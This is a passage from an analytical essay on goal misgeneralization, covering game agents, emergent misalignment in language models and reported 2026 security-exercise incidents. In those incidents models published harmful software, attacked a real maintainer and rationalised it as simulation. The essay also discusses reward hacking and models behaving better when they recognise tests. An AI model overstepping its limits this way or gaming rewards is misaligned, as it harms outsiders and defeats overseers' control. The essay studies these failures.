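Other evidence suggests that many agent failures are unsystematic. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses 22 leading models, each of which attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,376 combinations of model and task (about 22%), the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. The model evidently could do those tasks, so making its behaviour more consistent between runs might help more than making it more capable.

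None of this is strong evidence against goal misgeneralization, because these tests were not designed to detect it. The ordinary CoinRun levels could not reveal the coin agent's proxy either. When Mishra and colleagues deliberately introduced a proxy, one model made a very consistent error, choosing option A almost every time.

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They expect the first part to shrink to zero as models become more capable. The coin agent gives a reason to doubt this, since it was very good at its training levels and its departure from the objective appeared only when the coin was moved.

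A system can also have low error while pursuing the wrong objective. Arghal and colleagues warn that such a system may seem helpful because good behaviour serves its objective. It would show little bias or variance until it had a reason to behave differently.

Emergently misaligned models fall between the two kinds of failure. Weckauff and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to many more questions when they had ten attempts than when they had one, so they were not reliably malicious. Most of the evidence also consists of single answers, and saying something malicious takes much less competence than finding a route through a new maze to the wrong corner. Tagade and colleagues presented scenarios in which a model could disable oversight or frame a colleague, but the models had no tools to carry out such plans.

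### How close the resemblance is

Language models and game agents share an abstract pattern: the training data fits more than one rule, and the learner follows an unintended one when the rules lead to different behavior. The experiments with planted proxies are enough to establish this, and the definition from Shah and colleagues can apply to both. But we can't predict from this pattern alone which rule a model will learn.

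Games and language models may be more alike in how learning proceeds. Brown and Young found that old goals affect new ones, and fine-tuning likewise seems to build on what a model learned earlier. Ease of learning may also matter in both settings. Costa and Vicente cite work suggesting that broad misalignment can be easier to learn than a narrow failure, much as running right may be easier to learn than finding the coin. However, these parallels come from separate experiments. Brown and Young tested one kind of network in one kind of maze, and their formula has not yet predicted how a language model will generalize from one fine-tuning task to another.

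The evidence is weakest for a shared internal representation. Researchers can redirect both the maze agent and GPT-4o by changing a small part of their internal activity, but that part tracks the cheese's location in the maze agent and corresponds to a kind of character in GPT-4o. Neither is obviously a stored goal, and the coin agent may not have needed to represent a goal.

### Remedies in both settings

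The main remedy in the games was to add situations in which the proxy fails. Shuffling the answer options is a close counterpart, and it restored most of Mishra and colleagues' models.

Good examples also reverse emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 pieces of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment score of 0.5%. A coin agent would be unlikely to improve after practising an unrelated game. The health advice seems to have restored a general way of behaving that GPT-4o already had, whereas the coin agent had no earlier coin-seeking behaviour to restore. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated examples had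 suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

Inoculation prompting, which requests the bad behaviour during training, resembles Armstrong and colleagues' method for the coin agent, in which a person chose between two possible goals. Marks and colleagues explain that insecure code written on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice, so training on it no longer favours a malicious character. Both methods give the learner information about which interpretation of its training data is right, but inoculation relies on the model's ability to understand requests, which a game agent lacks.

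One way to reduce misalignment in language models, mixing a model's descriptions of itself into harmful training data, has no obvious counterpart in games. Tagade and colleagues generated these descriptions from questions about consciousness and added them to the data on unpopular artistic tastes. In GPT-4.1, this reduced misalignment more than inoculation or adding ordinary harmless examples did, and combining the descriptions with inoculation reduced it further. Adding the largest number of descriptions increased the number of training examples by 50%, and the researchers made this comparison with only one model and one harmful dataset.

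## Whether broad pretraining removes misleading correlations

The game agents improved when designers added situations in which the proxy failed, and moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference. A language model is trained on much more varied data than that before anyone fine-tunes it. Its pretraining text describes coins in many places and rarely links them to the right-hand end of anything. If variety corrected the coin agent, a pretrained model should need little correction.

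Shah and colleagues offer some support for this argument. They write that scale can often make models more robust, and they count pretraining as one way to add scale. But their coin experiment tested more varied levels, so it isn't evidence about pretraining.

A direct test would be to pretrain one of two identical networks, fine-tune both on the same ambiguous task, and then compare them in situations where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. This is hard to do with language models, because a network without pretraining cannot read a maths problem.

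The experiments with planted proxies are half of that test. Every model in them had ordinary pretraining, and many still chose option A or followed the planted notes almost every time, so pretraining does not guarantee that a model will avoid relying on a misleading correlation. These experiments cannot measure how much pretraining helps because they include no unpretrained model for comparison.

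These results also leave the effect of size unclear, because some of the larger models took the shortcut and others did not. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for systematic work on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale, and a comparison across two or three model families only begins that work.

### Broad reading and narrow tasks

Pretraining text can include counterexamples to the idea that coins are always on the right, because that is false of coins in general. But when fine-tuning creates a correlation of its own, no text the model read earlier can be an exception to it. For example, the answer to every question in Mishra and colleagues' training set was A, which was a fact about that training set rather than the world.

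Pretraining can change which goal a model learns more easily. A person who has never played CoinRun but knows what coins are would probably guess that the goal is to get the coin. A pretrained model might start out biased toward the same goal. If it also plays well enough to reach the coin every time, the reward won't push it toward a different one. So pretraining can improve the model's inductive bias even though the reward is just as ambiguous.

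Broad pretraining helps least reliably when the model starts out bad at the task and the proxy offers a quicker way to improve. This was true of Mishra and colleagues' models because they had to answer before they could reason.

A large amount of pretraining doesn't prevent a small, narrow dataset from changing a model's behavior. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of insecure code changed how GPT-4o answered unrelated questions. On the persona account, broader pretraining might make this worse, because a model that has learned more characters has more that narrow training could bring out.

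Pretraining seems to make misgeneralization easier to fix, because a model that has kept its earlier skills needs only a little varied training to start using them again. However, someone must first notice that the order of the options needs shuffling.

### What models read about AI

Pretraining text also introduces new correlations. Many research papers and novels describe machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. A model that predicts this text well will predict that an AI in a high-stakes situation behaves badly. If developers then ask the model to play the part of an AI, it may behave as it predicts an AI would. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

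The expectation is accurate about the text, just as the coin agent's habit of running right led it to the coin in every training level. It is misleading only as a guide to what developers want from an assistant.

Tice and colleagues, who found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, also trained two models that test this idea more directly. One learned from text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs chose the misaligned action. These documents made up about 1% of the training text, as did the documents about good behaviour.

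In each of the test's 4,174 questions, the misaligned action had some appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated thousands of matching documents. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
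|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is more informative because the article questions closely resembled the added documents. Extra stories of misaligned AIs made no difference in that column, but extra stories of well-behaved AIs made a very large one, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular scenarios.

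The second row is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI has a harmful effect, but the two models differed in more than the text about AI they were trained on. The blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including negative passages about intelligent non-human entities, such as evil AI systems and HAL 9000, and the researchers replaced what was removed by repeating other documents.

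All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action less often (9% of the time) than the model trained on ordinary text (34%). The model that had read extra stories of misaligned AIs also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, which does not fit a simple account in which models learn to behave like the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

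### A test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues kept most of the benefit when they added the good documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of the training that produces a base model. This made the method easy for other developers to try. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models.

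The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, or about 340 million tokens (words and fragments of words). They trained another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and the third skipped this stage. They then fine-tuned all three on mathematics, coding and question answering to teach them to reason. They left out safety training because it could have masked or magnified the effect of the documents.

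On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with the version trained on good behaviour the most aligned. All three scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. Those differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The difference between the versions trained on good and bad AI behaviour mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. OpenAI used seven chat tests, one of which measured deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic. The two versions scored similarly on five of the tests. The version trained on good behaviour did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the version trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare.

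Both of these versions did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without the extra documents, possibly because the documents' focus on alignment mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on six of the seven chat tests rose during this training, although none of it was safety training.

The researchers also tested the versions as agents, for instance on coding problems that could be solved only by cheating. The version trained on good behaviour was the most aligned in some of these tests and the least aligned in another. On average, the three did not differ significantly.

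Both studies found an effect on the multiple-choice questions they had in common, but it is not clear why the effect went no further in OpenAI's model. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their 340 million tokens of invented documents may be too few. Tice and colleagues' base models were trained on about 5.5 billion, 16 times as many. OpenAI's researchers also tried only one kind of document. For now, there is good evidence that training on writing about AI affects how a model answers questions resembling that writing, but only weak evidence that it affects what a reasoning agent does.

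### Features that never change

Shah and colleagues describe how variety is also limited by features of the world that stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the system could have learned either to book restaurants or to arrange meetings wherever she preferred. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the system urges her to go to the restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID.

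A pretrained model would have some advantages here, because it would have read about earlier epidemics and would know why someone might want to stay at home. But Shah and colleagues point out that the scheduler could know Alice prefers a video call and still book the restaurant. Reading about a change in the world prepares a model to understand it, but doesn't settle which goal the model will pursue when the change happens.

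Broad knowledge can even make the two goals diverge. In another of Shah and colleagues' stories, a system learns to write software changes that human programmers accept by clicking a "merge" button. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write good software. Then the system learns enough from the internet to find other ways to get them, including theft and bribery. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, so it illustrates a possibility but is not evidence that it will happen.

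Many features always stay fixed, and designers cannot vary them all. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the continued use of ordinary computers rather than quantum ones. Choosing which features to vary is also difficult, since designers often fail to include the right variety even for a task as simple as classifying images. If many powerful AI systems were in use, a change in one fixed feature might cause a few to fail, and their failures could change conditions for the rest.

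Most of these examples are hypothetical. A better one may come from cybersecurity testing, where an assumption that had been safe stopped being true.

### When the target of an exercise is real

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find hidden data on a practice network. The targets normally exist only for the exercise, so there are no outsiders to harm, and "get the data" and "get the data without harming outsiders" require the same behaviour. In 2026, it emerged that some exercises had left real people and companies within the models' reach.

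*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems. The prompts described the exercises as having no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

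Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. Calling them goal misgeneralization is an interpretation, though Anthropic suggests something close to it when it says that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models "may be biased towards concluding they are in one" whenever they are uncertain.

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. When Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only 1% of its actions.

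Anthropic also looked for the same excuse in the model's reinforcement learning. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was fake. The model was right that the websites were fake. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that rewards were not strengthening it overall.

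### Whether a mistaken belief explains it

If Mythos 5's only error had been mistaking a real target for a simulated one, correcting that error should have made it stop. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led to the most thorough check of this prediction.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of an exercise in 9 of 43 runs in July 2026. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm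 resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary, then added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing.

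Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Yet with only about four edits, when the researchers asked it about the situation directly, it usually answered correctly that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results count strongly against a simple mistaken belief as the explanation, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic's own replays gave more mixed results. The table shows both sets of experiments, although they measured different actions over different lengths of time.

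| Model | Information added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, harmful software | Technical signs that the network was real | No clear change; it took the next step about 45% of the time at the main decision |
| Mythos 5, harmful software | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It always dropped the original route, but in 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5, software project | Up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was real | It continued in every run |
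| Mythos 5, software project | The same edits and an instruction not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It backed off in 100% of runs, up from 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established real business | Contact with the real site went from 69% to 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Contact with the real site fell from 69% to 23% |

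The internal research model fits the fixed-feature explanation best. It had spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and reached the wrong conclusion. Its behaviour changed when Anthropic told it the correct answer. When the model was given an approved way to give up on a broken exercise, it did so in every run within four turns of losing its original target.

Opus 4.7 does not fit, because it knew it was dealing with a real company. The company had almost the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed it had permission. If anything was constant in this case, it was that whatever a model can reach during an exercise is part of the exercise.

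Mythos 5 is the hardest to explain, since a plain statement stopped its original plan in one replay and similar statements failed in the other. The position of the information may partly explain this. Anthropic's statement was in the latest output the model had received, while the institute's edits were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. An agent that has begun a plan seems inclined to continue it, as the trading agents did when they copied their own past behaviour.

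### Reasons that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of bad argument in their answers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding tool in 90% of its answers, though plenty of human developers have such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

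In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the date was correct. The date may be a clearer fixed feature than the simulated targets, because a model's pretraining text, however varied, always comes from before its release. This interpretation is tentative, since the model could have picked up the argument because it was convenient.

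Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation along those lines, which they call motivated reasoning. They hypothesise that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They also suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would explain why Mythos 5 could say that an attack was harmful and still carry it out. They admit that their evidence is indirect, because they had little information about how the models were trained.

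This suggests a different proxy from the one about simulations. A model might have learned to finish the task, although its developers wanted it to finish the task within limits. The two goals would earn the same reward wherever the limits didn't interfere with the task. That would be goal misgeneralization, and Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation would be closer to an excuse for its behavior than a cause of it.

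However, it would be reward misspecification if training sometimes rewarded the model for crossing a limit. Anthropic suspects that this happened. When it tested how readily its models try to leave a restricted environment, it judged that reward hacking was most likely the main reason they differed. It also built a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI models had carried out in another incident. Eight production Claude models never reproduced the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs.

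The problem appears in models from more than one company. In the replays, six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and only three models clearly showed it when asked only whether the maintainer was real. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulator too often for the comparison to be fair.

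### Adding the missing situations

Anthropic's most promising remedy is similar to moving the coin in CoinRun. It takes an ordinary training task, makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. In such a task, finishing by any means and staying within limits no longer call for the same behaviour.

Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but released a version of the model trained without them. It had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the released version more usable. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy's average score for biased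 reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

This is good evidence that variety in fine-tuning can do what pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning had not. However, the test used only 12 scenarios and measured how the model reasoned rather than how often it caused harm.

Newer models also behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver a malicious payload to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's version of the test counted a wider range of severe actions and was designed to provoke them. The rates there were 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

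Greater ability does not explain the improvement. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped before attacking, their main stated reason was a practical obstacle, not the harm the attack would do. A more capable model with the same priorities would overcome more of those obstacles.

The newer Claude models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. A model could learn to respect the limits only when a situation looks like a test, as a new proxy for always respecting them, because both behaviours would earn the same score in every test that the model can recognise.

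## How critics judged the original demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. When they announced the work in 2021, they hoped to convince machine-learning researchers, especially those who study distribution shift, that the problem exists. They expected many people in AI safety to find it obvious already.

The team modeled their demonstration on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an OpenAI agent earned more points by driving in circles than by finishing the race. The boat had drawn attention to faulty rewards, and the team wanted the coin agent to draw attention to wrong goals that arise under a correct reward. One early reader advised them to post short clips because the boat video was funny and easy to share.

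One clear case is enough to show that goal misgeneralization can happen. Rohin Shah, who later worked on DeepMind's replication, was glad that someone had finally run the experiments. He especially liked CoinRun because the agent's abilities had clearly carried over while its goal had not. Shah was not impartial, since he had advised the team and later proposed the name "goal misgeneralization".

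ICML accepted the paper by Langosco and colleagues in 2022, but the reviewers' reports do not appear to be public. The known objections come from forum readers, philosophers and the researchers themselves.

### Examples that someone designed

The complaint that the researchers put the misleading correlations there themselves is truer of some games than others. In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of the level by default, as Shah and colleagues point out, so the researchers left the training levels alone and moved the coin only for the test. In the first maze game, they fixed the cheese in the corner for training and then tested the agent on the ordinary game, so CoinRun is the better example.

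When asked whether the results had taken much "coaxing", Shah frankly described how his team had found its examples. He was working from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong.

| Example | Adjustment needed |
|---|---|
| Agent that followed a misleading partner | None |
| InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting | None |
| Gopher's needless questions | None once the team had the idea |
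| Shields in Monster Gridworld | A good deal |
| Tree chopping | The first design failed; a simpler one needed some tuning |
| Summaries with invented facts | Abandoned |

From the start, the team wanted Monster Gridworld to produce an agent that kept collecting shields it no longer needed. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In other versions the agent seemed to wander at random, perhaps because the apples and shields were so close together that it didn't need to plan a route. Shah thought spreading the objects out had probably fixed this.

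Spreading out the objects made the agent more competent, and any test of goal misgeneralization requires a competent agent. Speeding up the monsters made shields more valuable, which strengthened the proxy. The complaint about built-in correlations therefore applies much more to the faster monsters than to the wider spacing.

The abandoned example involved a language model that summarized news articles. The team guessed that the model might learn to value stating facts about the world, and would then invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes invented them, but its behaviour was strange in general rather than directed at a goal. Shah said the team had tried many other ideas that never became good enough to publish.

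The published examples are the attempts that succeeded in producing goal misgeneralization. Nobody counted how many attempts were made, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens. Shah and colleagues concede that examples designed to show goal misgeneralization are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

Two of the examples came from systems that other people had trained for other purposes, but one of these, InstructGPT, may be a case of reward misspecification instead. The partner-following agent is therefore the only clear example that nobody set out to create, and someone still had to give it a bad partner to expose the problem. These objections don't refute the claim that goal misgeneralization can happen, but a longer list of designed examples would not be evidence that it is common.

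### An old problem under a new name

Machine-learning researchers had studied similar failures for years. They call a network's reliance on features that work only in familiar conditions "shortcut learning", and they call a problem "underspecified" when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues note the resemblance themselves and accept that CoinRun and the mazes are underspecified. They add that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in such games if the learner's inductive biases do not match what the designers want.

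They also mention a precedent in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward behind it. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that this can fail for two reasons. First, some changes to a reward, such as doubling every value, don't change the best course of action. Second, two rewards may call for different behaviour only in situations the program has not observed. "Reach the coin" and "reach the wall" are an example as long as every coin is beside the wall.

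"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues for treating goal misgeneralization separately because a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could do more harm than one that stops functioning. Earlier work on distribution shift had largely failed to distinguish the two. The paper calls goal misgeneralization a natural category with its own causes and problems, much like a network's vulnerability to inputs altered to fool it.

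The experiments clearly support the part of this defence that says the two failures look different, but they don't show that the competent one is worse. The coin agent only ends up jumping at a wall, and the key hoarder opens its last chests late. The paper cites theoretical work by other researchers for the claim about severity. Of the published examples, the partner-following agent comes closest to supporting that claim, because its skill at following led it to do worse than an agent moving at random.

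One forum reader called DeepMind's examples capability failures. The reader argued that an agent will of course fail if its environment suddenly changes and it has no chance to learn from the change. The tree-chopping agent could keep learning, and it recovered after nearly clearing the forest.

Shah had already answered part of this. Even an agent that never stops learning has only its past experience to guide it in a new situation, so every new situation is a kind of test. The tree-chopping agent recovered because trees in that game grow back. If a small change to the rules stopped them from growing back, the agent could never recover from clearing the forest. Continued learning is therefore a good answer only when the agent can survive its first mistake and undo the damage.

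### A little variety fixes it

Some people have taken CoinRun as a reason for optimism, because moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to make the problem much rarer. One of them raised this in the comments on Belrose and Pope's (2024) *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which is about a different topic. The essay discusses the fear that AI systems will become schemers, which behave well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is that a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

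Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. They take the case of a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit every example is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to most other sums, yet in practice the network learns to add. The number of wrong solutions is therefore a poor guide to how likely training is to find one.

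Their essay does not mention CoinRun, but the commenter saw the agent's behavior there as further evidence for the same point. A huge number of odd rules would have fitted the few levels with moved coins and then failed elsewhere. The agent learned to go for coins instead, presumably because the odd rules are more complicated. The commenter concluded that "there are many ways to perform well in training" is too weak an argument for expecting the wrong goal, but did not conclude that alignment is easy.

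Another commenter replied that the count should give more weight to goals that training produces easily, but that wrong goals would still far outnumber right ones. Neither side gave a calculation to support its position.

Steven Byrnes made a more effective argument, that a capable schemer would do well in any training, whatever its goal, because it would work out what its trainers wanted and do that. More varied training would not expose it, so the 2% result gives no reassurance about schemers. Byrnes added that scheming of this kind is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and doubted that it was a good way to think about even the best language models. The first commenter, who had considered rating the essay +9, lowered the rating to +1.

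The comparison with arithmetic also has a gap, because the network's new sums were of the same kind as its training sums. The coin agent passes that sort of test too, since it does very well on new levels with the coin in its usual place. Belrose and Pope cite research by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance in tests even when the test data look fairly different. But moving the coin hardly changes how a level looks. It matters because two rules that had always produced the same behavior now produce different behavior.

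Belrose and Pope prefer not to ask which rule a system is really following, because they think a system learns many habits that different situations bring out, and people describe the result as a goal. Turner and colleagues found something like this in the maze network. Belrose and Pope borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, the frog eats equally well either way. They argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to face. The coin agent met this standard until someone moved the coin, so the disagreement is about how well developers can foresee which situations a system will face.

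The same difficulty limits the easy fix of varying the coin's position, which the researchers knew to try because they already suspected what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues leave the question of which kinds of variety are most useful to future work, and Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate all the kinds that matter.

The ACE method, in which a person chose between two candidate rewards, partly avoids this problem. It resembles an approach that Armstrong and colleagues call diversification, which trains several models and then selects the most appropriate one instead of combining their answers. Designers don't have to guess the proxy in advance, but they do have to recognize the right goal and supply some situations in which the candidates differ, such as the levels with moved coins that ACE needed. Armstrong and colleagues use the word "solving" in their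 title, which overstates the result, since the agent collected about 72% of the coins.

### Language models as an exception

In 2022, another forum reader suggested to Shah that his team's results showed only that a system can pursue the wrong thing with surprising competence in odd circumstances, not that this happens by default. The reader thought even this limited claim did not apply to language models. The reader reasoned that a model in pretraining gets constant feedback from text that people wrote, so its abilities and its sense of what they are for should develop together. A game agent gets a reward only occasionally, and its network fits whatever else was happening at the time.

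Shah accepted the limited conclusion for the systems of the day, which were not very general or competent, but rejected it for future systems, which he expected to become both. He said that language models in strange circumstances still looked competent in some ways, but behaved so oddly that his team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them.

Later experiments count against a complete exception. Jia and Wu's language models learned from examples of correct answers to follow a misleading note, so infrequent rewards are not the only cause of goal misgeneralization. Shah's difficulty in finding a simple goal also remains, because many failures of language-model agents look more like distraction than steady pursuit of another goal.

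In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein criticize older arguments that treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. They argue that language models learn by imitating people, so their goals tend to be roughly human. But developers now also train models to reach correct answers that a computer can check. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people often find alien, and warn that such training may undo some of the effect of imitation. They do not discuss the coin agent, but their argument gives a reason to limit the forum reader's exception to pretraining.

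In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that a simple game-playing agent may come to value keys for their own sake. He thinks this is much less likely in a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of environments. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game gives points only for opened chests.

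Thorstad's claim that the game agent ignored the chests is overstated. The agent mostly just left the last ones until it had all the keys.

A more serious weakness is that Thorstad asked the model about the game instead of having it play. Arghal and colleagues' agent had to act, and in a grid with no door it sometimes picked up the useless key. Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack that, when asked, it usually described as out of bounds. A good answer shows that a model has knowledge the coin agent lacked, but it is weak evidence of what the model will do during a long task. Arghal and colleagues' agent still reached its goal in nearly every run on the grid with no door, which fits Thorstad's expectation that language models are unlikely to become hoarders.

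### From a coin to a catastrophe

Thorstad mainly addresses arguments that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Such arguments need much more than a wrong goal. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To pose the danger these arguments describe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it would accept that outcome. Thorstad concludes that no existing example of goal misgeneralization comes close to this, and that many of them depend on very simple systems.

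He is clearly right about the games. He wrote in June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Those incidents are much more serious than a game agent hoarding keys, but it is unclear whether they were goal misgeneralization, and they too fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

The original paper itself connected the games to possible catastrophe. In the introduction, Langosco and colleagues write that systems competently pursuing a wrong goal may tend to seek power and deceive their operators, and that a highly advanced one might prevent people from shutting it down. They present these as possibilities, citing other people's theoretical work, and did not test them in their experiments. They also state that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimization, the possibility that had worried Hubinger and colleagues.

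*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses CoinRun, which it calls a "well-known toy example", to explain how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The example illustrates this well, but it does not support the paper's further argument that such failures are "not unlikely" because deployment inevitably differs from training. The coin agent handled thousands of unfamiliar levels and went wrong only when a change separated the coin from the end of the level. The likelihood of the failure therefore depends on how often changes of that kind occur.

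Bengio and colleagues also write that goal misgeneralization alone is enough to lead to misaligned agency and the resulting catastrophic risks. They support this with separate arguments, for example that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gain power. They admit that the probability of catastrophe is very hard to determine, and appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. This kind of argument relies on CoinRun only to show that goal misgeneralization is possible.

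Describing reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization stretches the concept. In reward tampering, an AI takes control of the mechanism that provides its reward. The CoinRun agent instead ran past the coin, the only thing that would have earned it a reward. Its behavior is therefore not evidence for the argument about tampering, though that argument may have merit on other grounds.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about what the demonstrations show. They argue that training cannot guarantee that AI agents will behave well, and propose governing groups of agents from outside through monitoring, rules and sanctions. One of their reasons is that capable models can develop internal goals that persist through fine-tuning and prompting. They call studies of goal misgeneralization "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous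 goal emergence" and cite CoinRun as the classic experiment.

CoinRun is weak evidence that agents spontaneously form persistent internal goals. The studies inferred goals from agents' behaviour, which leaves open whether there was any goal inside the network. The agent's habit of running right was hardly spontaneous, since running right had led to the coin in every training level. The habit was also not especially persistent, because Armstrong and colleagues' agent learned to turn back for the coin after brief further training.

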